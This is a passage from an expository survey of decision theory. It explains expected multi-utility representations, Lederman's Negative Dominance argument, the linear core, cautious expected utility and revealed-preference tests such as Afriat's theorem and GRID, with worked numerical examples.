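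When the number of outcomes is infinite, the result depends on which form of continuity the observer assumes. One of Aumann's theorems was false as first stated, and a 1964 correction, also titled *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, repairs it with stronger assumptions. Leonetti proved that, for lotteries with finitely many prizes each, one natural form of continuity guarantees a representing set if and only if the possible outcomes are countable, meaning that they can be put in a finite or infinite list. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, found a similar dividing line in a more abstract setting. Sums of money between two limits are not countable, but the stronger continuity that Dubra and colleagues assume guarantees a representing set for them.

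### A case against independence for such agents

An expected multi-utility representation requires the full independence axiom. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) argues that agents with incomplete preferences have a special reason to violate this axiom.

A consumer may want more apples and more oranges but have no settled exchange rate between them. Gaining four apples for two oranges seems neither better nor worse to them than making no trade, and so does gaining four oranges for two apples. If a coin flip decides which trade takes place, the consumer gains one apple and one orange on average, which is better than no trade. If the set U contains one function that counts apples and another that counts oranges, the coin flip has a higher expected utility than no trade under both, so the consumer should prefer it. But whichever way the coin lands, the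 consumer gets a trade that they don't prefer to no trade.

Lederman calls the principle at stake Negative Dominance: an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Anyone with complete preferences who satisfies even the mildest dominance principle satisfies this one automatically. With incomplete preferences it conflicts with independence, and the proof needs little more than an agent who is neutral towards risk when only one kind of fruit is at stake:

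1. A coin flip between gaining and losing four apples is as good as no change. So is a coin flip between gaining and losing four oranges.
2. By independence, a fair coin that decides which of these two flips takes place is also as good as no change. The agent now has a one-in-four chance of each gain and each loss.
3. Add four oranges to the outcome in which the agent loses apples, and four apples to the outcome in which it loses oranges. By independence, the improved lottery is better than no change.
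4. Regroup the four outcomes. In two of them the agent gains four oranges, and in one of those it also loses four apples, so together they are as good as gaining four oranges for two apples. The other two are as good as gaining four apples for two oranges. By independence once more, a coin flip between the original trades is better than no change, which Negative Dominance rules out.

Lederman shows that the conflict remains even if the agent dislikes risk, values each extra apple less than the one before, or accepts some exchange rates, as long as there are still some trades in each direction that it can't compare with not trading.

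At least one of these assumptions must be given up, and people disagree about which. Lederman gives up independence and proves that a theory with a weaker version of it is consistent with Negative Dominance. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses a similar conflict to argue against incomparability itself. One could also give up Negative Dominance. A consumer who expects to face the coin flip a hundred times will almost certainly finish with more of both fruits by accepting every time, so that policy looks sensible even though no single trade does. This defence is weaker if the flip happens only once.

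The observer asks only what this particular agent does. If the agent accepts a gift of one apple and one orange but has no preference for the coin flip, and is risk-neutral about each fruit, then no set of utility functions represents its preferences over lotteries.

### The linear core

The obvious next move is to look for a part of the agent's preferences that does satisfy independence. Say that p is above q in the linear core, written p ≽′ q, under this condition:

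p ≽′ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r for every lottery r and every α above 0.

In words, the agent still finds p at least as good as q after the observer mixes both with any third lottery, in any proportion. Setting α to 1 leaves p and q unmixed, so every ranking in the core is also one of the agent's actual preferences. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2015), in *Stochastic Dominance Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, interpret the core as the rankings the agent is sure of.

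The core satisfies independence because a mixture of mixtures is itself a mixture. It is also the largest part of the preferences that does. If another part satisfies independence and puts p above q, it also puts every mixture of p above the matching mixture of q. The agent therefore has all those preferences, which is the condition for p to be above q in the core. If the agent's preferences are continuous, so is the core. It then satisfies every axiom that Dubra and colleagues require, and by their theorem a set of utility functions represents it. So an observer can extract a set of utilities from an agent that violates independence, though the set describes only some of the agent's choices.

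The agent with the squared term in Machina's example shows what such a set looks like. With apple at 0 and bread at 1, its local utility for pineapple is 0.5 near a sure apple and 0.75 near a sure pineapple, and every lottery in the triangle gives a value in that range. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that the local utility functions of a smooth agent, taken together, represent its linear core. So this agent prefers a sure pineapple to any chance of bread below 50 per cent, and prefers any chance of bread above 75 per cent to a sure pineapple. Mixing both options with the same lottery never reverses either preference. For chances in between, the choice depends on what else is in the mixture, which is why the agent switched from the bread gamble to the pineapple when both chances grew a hundredfold.

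Although each local function describes only small changes around one lottery, the whole collection determines comparisons between lotteries that are far apart. The result also extends Machina's theorem about risk by removing the smoothness assumption. An agent dislikes every increase in risk that leaves the average sum of money unchanged if and only if all the functions that represent its core are concave.

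The core is harder to observe than ordinary preferences because no finite number of mixtures proves that a comparison belongs to it, although one reversed mixture proves that it doesn't. An observer who knows the core perfectly still can't predict what the agent will choose when p is better under some of the utility functions and q is better under others, because two agents with the same core may choose differently in such cases.

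### Caution and the lowest certainty equivalent

Negative certainty independence, which the economist David Dillenberger introduced in 2010, closes this gap for lotteries over money. In symbols, if p ≽ x, where x is a sure sum, then

αp + (1−α)q ≽ αx + (1−α)q

for every lottery q and every α. The agent may like a sure thing more than independence allows, but never less.

The standard motivation is a pair of choices from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The first is between A, a sure 3,000, and B, an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. The second divides both chances by four, so C is a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and D is a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Independence allows A with C, or B with D, but many people choose A and D. Negative certainty independence permits this, because A is no longer certain once mixed with a chance of nothing, and forbids only B with C.

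Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, proved that an agent satisfies this axiom, along with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a preference for more money, exactly when it chooses in the following way. There is a set W of increasing utility functions. For each v in W, let c(p, v) be the certainty equivalent of p for an expected-utility agent with the function v. The agent's value for p is the lowest of these:

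V(p) = inf c(p, v), taken over all v in W.

Using the lowest certainty equivalent instead of the lowest expected utility has two advantages. Certainty equivalents are sums of money, so the observer can compare them across utility functions even though each function's scale is arbitrary. And a sure 3,000 is worth 3,000 under every function, so caution lowers the value of lotteries but not the value of sure amounts.

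Two functions are enough for the pattern of A and D. Let u₁(x) = −exp(−0.0002x) and u₂(x) = x^0.8. The certainty equivalents are:

| Lottery | Under u₁ | Under u₂ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B: 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| C: 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| D: 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

An agent with u₁ alone would choose A and C, and one with u₂ alone would choose B and D. The cautious agent chooses A and D because it values B by u₁ but C and D by u₂. Since u₁ and u₂ rank each pair in opposite orders, the linear core doesn't rank A against B or C against D. An observer can also infer this from the choices. The core can't rank A above B because mixing reverses the agent's preference, and it can't rank B above A because the agent prefers A. Since the core satisfies independence, it can't rank C and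 D either.

### How the proof works

The proof builds W from the linear core. The core satisfies independence, so it has an expected multi-utility representation. Because the agent always wants more money, the observer can choose increasing functions for this representation, and W is the set of those functions.

Negative certainty independence is used in only one step, which shows that the agent strictly prefers a sure sum to any lottery that is not above it in the core. Suppose that p is not above the sure sum x in the core. Then, for some way of mixing both with a third lottery in the same proportions, the agent strictly prefers the mixture containing x. The axiom rules this out if the agent finds p at least as good as x, so the agent must strictly prefer x to p.

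Now let x be the agent's certainty equivalent for p, so that the two are equally good. If x were higher than c(p, v) for some v in W, x would be better than p under that v. The core would then not put p above x, so the agent would strictly prefer x, a contradiction. If x were lower than all the c(p, v) by some margin, some slightly larger sum y would still be worse than p under every function in W. The core would then put p above y, so the agent would find p at least as good as y and strictly prefer p to x, which is also a contradiction. So x must equal the lowest of the certainty equivalents c(p, v).

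### How much of the set the observer learns

W is not unique. The observer can add a function that is less risk-averse than one already in the set without changing any choice, because the added function's certainty equivalents are never the lowest. But Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that, once every function is 0 at the worst prize and 1 at the best, there is a smallest set, unique up to its closed convex hull (the set plus all weighted averages of its members, and their limits). This smallest set is the one that represents the linear core. Every other set W that fits the agent's choices contains it, once the observer adds the averages and limits to both.

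Suppose an agent will pay at most $3,500 for an even chance of $10,000. It might have a single utility function that puts the gamble at $3,500, or a set of functions that put it anywhere from $3,500 to $4,500. An observer can't distinguish these agents by the price alone, but can by also looking at their choices between mixtures. In the earlier example, the agent's price for B is 2,904, and u₂, under which B is worth 3,026, doesn't affect that price. The observer can detect u₂ by raising the sure sum. The agent prefers a sure 3,000 to B, but this preference reverses when both chances are cut to a quarter of their original values. If the sure sum were 3,030, no mixture would reverse the preference. Reversals stop when the sure sum reaches the highest certainty equivalent in the minimal set.

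This requires the observer to search the right class of functions. If every function in W is a power function xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, then the one with the smallest a gives the lowest certainty equivalent for every lottery, and the agent behaves exactly like an expected-utility agent with that one function. An observer who fits only power functions will therefore never find a second one. (Recovering W from a limited number of answers is a separate problem, which belongs with finite choice data.)

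The theorem covers different agents than the theorems that keep a single formula do. A rank-dependent agent satisfies negative certainty independence only if it doesn't distort probabilities. Only some agents who satisfy betweenness satisfy the axiom. In the triangle, the axiom makes the indifference curve through the middle prize straight and at least as steep as any other. Marianne's conflicting measurements, a slope of 7/3 at the pineapple corner and 1 near the apple corner, would fit this if her prizes were sums of money. Her curves would violate the axiom if they kept getting steeper as the lotteries improved, as Machina's fanning-out hypothesis implies.

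### A taste for certainty, or indecision?

A quite different agent makes the same choices. She satisfies independence but can't compare every pair of lotteries, and she must choose anyway. Whenever she can't rank a lottery above a sure sum, she takes the sure sum. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva proved that exactly one complete and transitive ranking extends her preferences in this way, gives every lottery a certainty equivalent and still favours more money. This ranking orders lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent over W, where W is the set of utility functions that represents her original, incomplete preferences.

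So even with unlimited choice data, an observer can learn the functions in W but not whether the agent has complete preferences and a taste for certainty, or has incomplete preferences and plays safe when in doubt. This difference doesn't matter for prediction, but it could matter a good deal to someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Giving her lottery B instead of 3,000 overrides a preference if she has a settled taste for certainty, but not if she hasn't made up her mind between the two. Asking her might help settle which is true.

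Interpreting the representation as caution also requires every member of the set to be an expected-utility preference. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) shows that without this requirement, every preference that favours more money and gives each lottery a certainty equivalent has a cautious representation. For example, the set could contain just the agent's own preference. The representation is informative because each member of W must satisfy independence.

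### Doubts about probabilities

So far the agent has known the probabilities. When it doesn't, its indecision may come from its beliefs as well as its tastes. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes these two sources. The options are now acts, which give an outcome for each possible state of the world. For example, a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow is an act.

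*Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2018) gives such an agent two preference relations. Its mental preferences are its judgements about its own well-being, and may be incomplete. Its behavioural preferences describe its choices. Option f is behaviourally at least as good as option g if the agent sometimes or always picks f when offered the two. The paper assumes that the mental preferences satisfy independence and rank all the outcomes, so any doubt the agent has is about the state of the world. Two further assumptions connect the relations. If f is not mentally at least as good as g, the agent may pick g. If f is mentally better than g, and would still be better if the descriptions of the options were slightly wrong, the agent always picks f.

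These assumptions hold exactly when there are a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions over the states such that

- f is mentally at least as good as g when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in C;
- the agent may pick f over g when f's expected utility is at least as high under some distribution in C.

The set C is unique if it is closed and convex, and u is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. The observer therefore gets a single utility function and attributes all the agent's indecision to its beliefs.

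Suppose an agent's utility equals its dollars, and it thinks the chance of rain is between 30 and 50 per cent. A bet that pays $100 if it rains then has an expected value between $30 and $50. The agent may pick a sure $35 over the bet and the bet over a sure $45, but it never picks $35 over $45, so its choices are intransitive even though its mental preferences are transitive.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues give a test that lets an observer recover the mental preferences from these choices. The act f is mentally at least as good as g if everything the agent might pick over f is something it might also pick over g, and everything it might reject in favor of g is something it might also reject in favor of f. For example, the agent might pick $32 over the bet but would never pick it over the sure $35, so the bet isn't mentally at least as good as $35. It might reject $45 in favor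 of the bet but never in favor of $35, so $35 isn't mentally at least as good as the bet. The observer correctly concludes that the agent can't compare the two.

The test can fail if there are both a best and a worst possible outcome. Suppose outcomes run from −1 to 1, there are two states, and C contains every possible probability. One act pays 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and another does the reverse. Whatever the alternative, the agent might pick or reject either act, so the test wrongly implies that the two are mentally equally good. The paper's second test also works in this case. It replaces f with slight mixtures of f and a better act, replaces g with slight mixtures of g and a worse one, and checks whether the agent always picks the mixtures of f over those of g.

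In a more general version of the model, the agent finds some distributions in C less plausible than others and demands a larger advantage before acting on them. Two agents with the same mental preferences can then behave differently. The first test still recovers the mental preferences under somewhat stronger conditions, including that there are arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad outcomes.

This result is encouraging, but it relies on the assumed link between mind and behaviour. An agent in doubt might cautiously value each act at its lowest expected utility over C. Its choices would then be transitive but would violate independence, and the observer would have to look for the largest part of them that satisfies independence, as with the linear core. The result also requires a lot of data, because "never picks" means never in any number of repetitions. An observer who has watched ten choices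 can't distinguish an option the agent never picks from one it rarely picks.

The same mathematics can describe the observer's doubts instead of the agent's. In robust ordinal regression, a decision analyst collects a client's rankings of a few options and finds every model of a given kind that fits them. The analyst infers that f is necessarily better than g if it scores at least as high in all the models, and possibly better if it does so in some. The formulas match those for mental and behavioural preferences, but the analyst's set shrinks as the client answers more questions, whereas C stays the same size however long the observer watches.

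An agent can also be indecisive without fully satisfying independence. The model in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty* (2024) has one utility function and two sets of beliefs (probability distributions). The agent prefers an act to a sure outcome only if the act does better under every distribution in the first set, and prefers the sure outcome only if the sure outcome does better under every distribution in the second. The model requires independence only for mixtures with sure outcomes.

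### Beliefs from weaker axioms

If the observer wants only the agent's beliefs, much less is necessary. The philosopher Frank Ramsey's method, from 1926, was to find an outcome m that is exactly as good to the agent as a bet that gives a better outcome b if an event E happens and a worse outcome w otherwise. If the agent maximises expected utility, the probability of E is

[u(m) − u(w)] / [u(b) − u(w)].

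This gives 0.6 for an event that Marianne believes is 70 per cent likely, if she treats a 70 per cent chance as though it were 60 per cent.

*Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) avoids the error by comparing bets with the same two prizes. Suppose Marianne can bet on rain or on a coin landing heads, and either bet gives her bread if she wins and an apple if she loses. If she prefers to bet on rain, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. Her utilities for bread and an apple are the same in both bets, so they don't affect the comparison. Her distortion doesn't affect it either, because it changes the size of the probabilities but not their order.

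To measure the agent's probability of rain, the observer has her compare bets on rain with bets on sets of equally likely outcomes. Ten tosses of a coin that she considers fair have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 307 of them, but would rather bet on any 308 than on rain, then her probability of rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. With more tosses, the observer can make this range as narrow as needed.

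Neth proved that six axioms are enough for this procedure to yield exactly one probability function. The agent must prefer some outcome to another. It must rank all bets on the same two prizes completely and transitively, and the ranking can't depend on which two prizes they are. A sure win must be at least as good as a bet, and a bet at least as good as a sure loss. The agent must be able to divide the possibilities finely, as with the coin. Finally, adding the same extra way of winning to two bets must not change which one the agent prefers. This last axiom is a weak form of independence that applies only to bets over two prizes. An agent can satisfy all six axioms and still make Allais's choices, prefer a stochastically worse lottery, or find almost all other options incomparable.

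The theorem still doesn't apply to some agents. A person who enjoys gambling may prefer a bet to a sure win. Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes may have beliefs, but no choice will reveal them. An agent who thinks the chance of rain is between 30 and 50 per cent can't say whether rain is more likely than an event with a 40 per cent chance, so its ranking of bets is incomplete.

Neth's motive is partly practical. Telling people to maximise expected utility is useless advice if the adviser can measure their beliefs only if they already do so. The new method removes this circularity for probabilities but not for utilities, because comparing bets on two prizes shows only which prize the agent prefers, not by how much.

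## What a finite record of choices rules out

The representation theorems assume an observer who knows how the agent would choose between any two lotteries. A real observer has only a finite list of choices. Each choice rules out the utility functions under which the agent would have chosen something else, and the remaining functions make up the identified set. The size of this set also depends on the observer's assumptions, and the same list can leave a tiny set under one assumption and almost every utility function under another.

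### Purchases that no utility function fits

An observer might assume only that the agent has some utility function and that, whatever it already has, some small change would make it better off. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat worked out which records of purchases are incompatible with these assumptions.

Suppose an agent repeatedly splits a budget between two assets. Each unit of the first pays a dollar if a coin lands heads, and each unit of the second pays a dollar if it lands tails. Write (2, 1) for a bundle that pays $2 on heads and $1 on tails. When the assets cost $1 and $2, the agent buys (1, 2) for $5, although (2, 1) would have cost only $4. When the prices are swapped, it buys (2, 1) for $5, although (1, 2) would have cost only $4. Each time, it could have used the remaining dollar to buy something better than the cheaper bundle. Each bundle would therefore have to be better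 than the other, so no utility function fits these choices.

In general, a purchase reveals that the bundle was at least as good as any other the agent could afford, and better than any that cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of these comparisons, of any length, in which at least one comparison is strict. By Afriat's theorem, every finite record that satisfies GARP fits some utility function.

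The proof constructs one. Let cₜₛ be the cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t, minus what the agent spent on purchase t. The observer looks for numbers φₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ above zero, such that for all s and t

φₛ ≤ φₜ + λₜcₜₛ.

Here φₜ is the utility of bundle t, and λₜ is the value of an extra dollar at purchase t. Adding these inequalities around a cycle cancels the φs, as *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) shows, and leaves a sum of terms λₜcₜₛ that must be at least zero. That is impossible if the agent could afford every alternative in the cycle and one of them was strictly cheaper. So a solution exists only if the record satisfies GARP. It is harder to prove that GARP guarantees a solution, but it does. Given one, let U(x) be the lowest value, over all purchases t, of

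φₜ + λₜ(cost of x at the prices of purchase t − amount spent on purchase t).

The inequalities make U equal to φₜ at bundle t. For any bundle the agent could have bought instead, the bracket is zero or negative, so U is at most φₜ. Each purchase therefore maximises U among the bundles the agent could have bought.

The inequalities usually have many solutions. Suppose the agent bought (2, 1) at prices of $1 and $2, and (1, 2) at the reverse prices, spending $4 each time. The other bundle would have cost $5, so the inequalities are φ₂ ≤ φ₁ + λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ + λ₂. If both λs are 1, any φ₁ and φ₂ that differ by at most 1 satisfy both, and the observer can't tell which bundle the agent prefers. The sizes of the φs also mean little because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out, any increasing transformation of U fits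 equally well.

U is also concave because it is the minimum of several linear functions. So any record that fits some utility function also fits a concave one. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls this feature of the theorem remarkable given how little the theorem assumes. No finite record can show that an agent's utility function isn't concave. If an agent's indifference curve has a dent, the agent never needs to buy a bundle inside it, since at any prices some bundle outside the dent is at least as good a buy. A purchase also never shows that the agent would have been unhappy with the alternatives.

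### Lottery choices as linear inequalities

Afriat's conditions don't use probabilities. If the coin is fair, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are the same lottery, but the conditions still allow the agent to prefer one to the other. An observer who knows the probabilities and assumes expected utility learns much more from each choice.

If the agent chooses lottery p over lottery q, then

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)u(xᵢ) ≥ 0.

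Because the probabilities are known, each choice gives a linear inequality in the unknown utilities. Once the observer has set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, each inequality rules out the possible utilities on one side of a flat boundary. The remaining possibilities form a polytope, which is an interval for one unknown utility, a polygon for two, and a solid with flat faces for three. A computer can quickly check whether any possibilities remain, and can find the highest and lowest value of each utility.

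Take prizes of $0, $50 and $100, with u($0) = 0, u($100) = 1 and u($50) = v. The agent makes two choices:

- It takes a sure $50 over a 60 per cent chance of $100, so v ≥ 0.6.
- It takes a 25 per cent chance of $100 over a 40 per cent chance of $50, so 0.25 ≥ 0.4v, or v ≤ 0.625.

Two answers have narrowed v to an interval of width 0.025.

Now suppose the observer assumes rank-dependent utility instead, with an unknown weighting function w. The sure $50 is worth v and the 60 per cent chance of $100 is worth w(0.6), so the first answer implies w(0.6) ≤ v. The second implies w(0.25) ≥ w(0.4)v. Together,

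w(0.6) ≤ v ≤ w(0.25)/w(0.4).

The answers rule out no value of v strictly between 0 and 1. For any such v, both conditions hold if w(0.6) equals v, w(0.4) is any smaller positive number, and w(0.25) is v times w(0.4). These weights still rise with probability. A single weighting function can also allow most of this range. If w(0.25) = 0.081, w(0.4) = 0.09 and w(0.6) = 0.1, then v can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

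| What the observer assumes about w | Values of v that fit both answers |
|---|---|
| w(p) = p (expected utility) | 0.6 to 0.625 |
| w(0.25) = 0.3, w(0.4) = 0.4, w(0.6) = 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| w(0.25) = 0.1, w(0.4) = 0.2, w(0.6) = 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Nothing, except that it rises with probability | Anything strictly between 0 and 1 |

The agent's answers are the same in every row, so the narrow interval in the first row comes mainly from that row's assumption. If the third row describes the agent, the interval from 0.6 to 0.625 doesn't contain the true v, and the observer couldn't tell this from the two answers. More answers could narrow the interval in the last row if the observer used the tradeoff method or also measured the weights.

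Under betweenness, both bounds still hold, but they apply to different numbers, so neither restricts the other. The utility of $50 is at least 0.6 at the level of a sure $50, and at most 0.625 at the level of a 25 per cent chance of $100.

The inequalities are weak because an indifferent agent must still pick something. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, tested how common indifference is by letting 138 people pick several options from each of 50 menus of gift cards. The choices of 100 of them were reasonably close to maximising some ranking, and for 83 per cent of those people the best-fitting ranking contained at least one tie. An observer who treated every choice as a strict preference would sometimes rule out the agent's true preferences.

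### Striking out functions from a set

An observer who doubts full independence can also assume negative certainty independence instead. The agent then values each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent over a set W of utility functions, and the observer can approximate W from above.

Suppose the agent finds a coin flip between $0 and $100 exactly as good as a sure $40. The agent's value for the flip is the lowest that any function in W gives it, so no function in W can value the flip at less than $40. Any function with u($40) above 0.5 does, so the observer can rule it out. Each new certainty equivalent rules out more functions, but never one in W.

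The recorded choices also set a lower bound on the agent's value for other lotteries. Suppose a lottery pays $40 with probability 0.5, $100 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. Every remaining function values it at $40 or more, so the agent must too.

A choice between a lottery and a sure sum rules out utility functions only when the agent takes the lottery. If the agent takes a sure $50 over a 60 per cent chance of $100, the observer can rule out nothing, because a single cautious function in W is enough to explain the choice. If the agent takes the lottery instead, the observer can rule out every function with v($50) above 0.6, on a scale where v($0) = 0 and v($100) = 1. Even if the observer knew the certainty equivalent of every lottery, they could identify only the largest set of functions that fits, not the smallest.

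### Testing theories on budget choices

Many experiments ask people to divide a budget instead of choosing between two lotteries. A single purchase then implies infinitely many inequalities, one for each affordable bundle. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, proved that the observer needs to check only finitely many of them. The observer lists zero and every payment in a purchased bundle, then checks only bundles made up of those amounts. If some increasing utility function on the list makes each purchase at least as good as every such bundle the person could afford, and strictly better than any that cost less than the full budget, then a continuous, increasing function on all amounts fits the record. Polisson and colleagues named this method GRID when they published it in 2020.

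The proof rounds every payment in an affordable bundle down to the nearest listed amount. The resulting bundle is also affordable, and the observer has already checked it. A step function that gives each amount the utility of the listed amount it rounds down to therefore fits the purchases. The rest of the proof turns this step function into a continuous, increasing one.

In one example, the agent buys (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three different budgets, so the list of amounts is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. At the first purchase, the agent could afford 18 other bundles made up of amounts on the list. The observer has to compare only two of them with (2, 4), because each of the other 16 pays no more on either side of the coin than (2, 4) or one of those two. If the coin is fair, giving the listed amounts utilities of 0, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9 satisfies all the inequalities, so the purchases are consistent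 with expected utility.

For rank-dependent utility, the observer compares the same bundles, but each inequality now multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown utility. With two assets, the observer can handle this by trying many values for the weights and solving a linear problem for each.

The two theories can give different verdicts on the same purchases. Adapting an example from the paper, suppose the coin is fair and the agent buys:

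- (10, 10) at prices of $1 and $2, when (16, 7) costs the same;
- (16, 16) at prices of $2 and $1, when (10, 28) costs the same;
- (7, 28) at prices of $5 and $2, when (10, 16) costs less.

Under expected utility, the first two purchases imply 2u(10) ≥ u(16) + u(7) and 2u(16) ≥ u(10) + u(28). Adding these and cancelling gives u(10) + u(16) ≥ u(7) + u(28). The third purchase implies the opposite, so no utility function fits all three. But a rank-dependent agent with a suitable concave utility function could make all three purchases if it gives the worse payment a weight of two thirds.

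People also make mistakes. Polisson and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which 93 students at Berkeley each made 50 purchases, and only 16 satisfied GARP exactly. To allow for error, they used Afriat's efficiency index, which shrinks every budget by the same factor until the purchases fit. An index of 0.95 means that each purchase was at least as good as anything that cost up to 95 per cent as much. Afriat's construction still works on the shrunken budgets, as *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) proves. These are the numbers of students who passed at 0.95:

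| Theory | Odds of 1/2 and 1/2 (47 students) | Odds of 1/3 and 2/3 (46 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function (GARP) | 32 | 29 |
| Some utility function that respects stochastic dominance | 23 | 26 |
| Rank-dependent utility | 23 | 24 |
| Expected utility | 18 | 12 |
| Expected utility with a concave u | 10 | 5 |

About half of the students who passed GARP also passed expected utility. The test was hard to pass by chance. Polisson and colleagues generated random purchases that respected stochastic dominance at the same threshold, and at most 1 per cent passed expected utility. With unequal odds, rank-dependent utility accounted for the choices of twice as many students as expected utility did. The last row shows that concavity is testable here, unlike in Afriat's setting. But the 5 per cent allowance weakens the inequalities, which leaves a larger set of possible utility functions.

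Weakening independence helps only if the agent satisfies the remaining axioms. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) ran a harder version of the test with three assets. At a threshold of 0.95, the choices of 63.1 per cent of participants fitted some utility function, those of 28.0 per cent fitted one that respected stochastic dominance, and those of 16.1 per cent fitted expected utility. So at that threshold, the choices of most participants fitted no theory that keeps both a consistent ranking and stochastic dominance, whatever it assumes about independence.

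### When more data lead to the truth

New choices can only shrink the identified set, but the utility functions that remain may not converge to the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent prefers more money, and the observer asks about ever more sums between $0 and $1 but never about $0 itself. A utility function that falls from 1 at $0 to 0 at some tiny sum, then climbs back to 1 at $1, fits every answer if that tiny sum is smaller than any the observer has asked about. As questions accumulate, the observer can keep moving the dip closer to zero. In the limit, $0 is as good as any other sum. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) found that, whatever the agent's preferences are, preferences that fit each successive finite set of its choices can even converge to indifference between all options.

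Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give conditions that prevent this. The space of options must be mathematically well behaved, as the usual spaces of lotteries and bundles are. There are three more substantial requirements:

- The questions must eventually use options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and must compare every pair of the options used.
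- The preferences under consideration must be locally strict. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be options arbitrarily close to them for which the first is strictly better. This rules out thick bands of indifference.
- The class of preferences must be closed, so that a sequence of preferences in the class can't converge to one outside it. The moving dip violates this condition, because its limit isn't locally strict.

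It then doesn't matter which fitting preference the observer picks at each stage. Every such sequence converges to the agent's actual preference.

The expected-utility preferences over a finite list of prizes satisfy the conditions on the class, if the observer leaves out total indifference. So does a much larger class of preferences that need not satisfy independence. When the prizes are sums of money and every lottery gives each prize a positive probability, it is enough for the preferences to be continuous, respect a strict form of stochastic dominance and satisfy a weak version of transitivity. Given enough questions, an observer can therefore learn how an agent ranks lotteries without assuming independence.

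When the agent makes mistakes, there may be no preference that fits all its choices. Chambers and colleagues propose picking the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. Suppose the agent in the $50 example also chooses a sure $50 over a 70 per cent chance of $100, and a 65 per cent chance of $100 over a sure $50. These choices imply v ≥ 0.7 and v ≤ 0.65, so no v fits all four of the agent's choices. Values from 0.6 to 0.625 contradict only one choice, and all other values contradict at least two.

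This method also converges to the agent's true preferences if the observer draws the questions at random from the whole range of lotteries and the agent is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one in every pair. The observer doesn't need to know how often the agent errs or on which questions. But if the agent usually gets some kind of question wrong, the observer will mistake the error for a preference.

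The guaranteed rate of learning is very slow. For expected utility over three prizes, when the agent's chance of error is bounded away from one half, the number of random questions guaranteed to be enough grows 65,536-fold each time the observer halves the permitted error in the utilities. This is an upper bound, so the method may need far fewer questions in practice. If the agent never errs and the observer chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, one more answer is enough to halve the interval for v.

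Inconsistent choices may also come from an agent with different preferences in different contexts. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) proposes a penalty for each preference added and each choice left unexplained. If errors are rare and the preferences lead to sufficiently different choices, minimising the total penalty finds the right number of preferences with high probability. In 500 observations of Danish households buying milk, five preferences explain every choice, but the fifth is needed for only eight observations, so Liang treats those eight as noise. Finding the preferences themselves is harder, because most sets of several preferences allow exactly the same choices as some other set.

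Even when the preferences converge, recovering a utility function requires normalising it. If u represents an agent's preferences, then so does 1 + u/k for any positive k, but as k grows these functions approach a constant, which represents indifference. *Recovering utility* avoids this by fixing utility at 0 for the smallest sum of money and 1 for the largest. Chambers and colleagues prove that the utility functions then converge whenever the preferences do, provided the agent maximises expected utility whenever it knows the probabilities and never prefers a stochastically worse option. For many theories of choice with unknown probabilities, the part of the formula that represents the agent's beliefs converges too.

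For agents that violate independence even when they know the probabilities, the paper proves the weaker result that certainty equivalents converge if preferences do, provided that the agents prefer more money and respect stochastic dominance. An observer can therefore learn what each lottery is worth to a cautious agent, but this result doesn't establish that a set of functions fitted to the agent's choices will converge to W.

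### Making decisions with a set

An observer who has only a set of utility functions can still predict the choices on which all of them agree, which are the necessary preferences of robust ordinal regression. With v between 0.6 and 0.625, expected utility implies that:

- a sure $50 is necessarily better than a 55 per cent chance of $100;
- a 65 per cent chance of $100 is necessarily better than a sure $50;
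- a 32 per cent chance of $100 is necessarily better than a 50 per cent chance of $50, which is worth at most 0.3125;
- a sure $50 and a 61 per cent chance of $100 are each possibly better than the other.

Under rank-dependent utility with an unknown w, the first prediction still holds because the agent has already turned down a 60 per cent chance, but the second no longer follows because w(0.65) may be above or below v. An observer who can ask another question should choose one whose answer the set leaves open. If one option is necessarily better, the agent's answer can test the theory but can't narrow the set.

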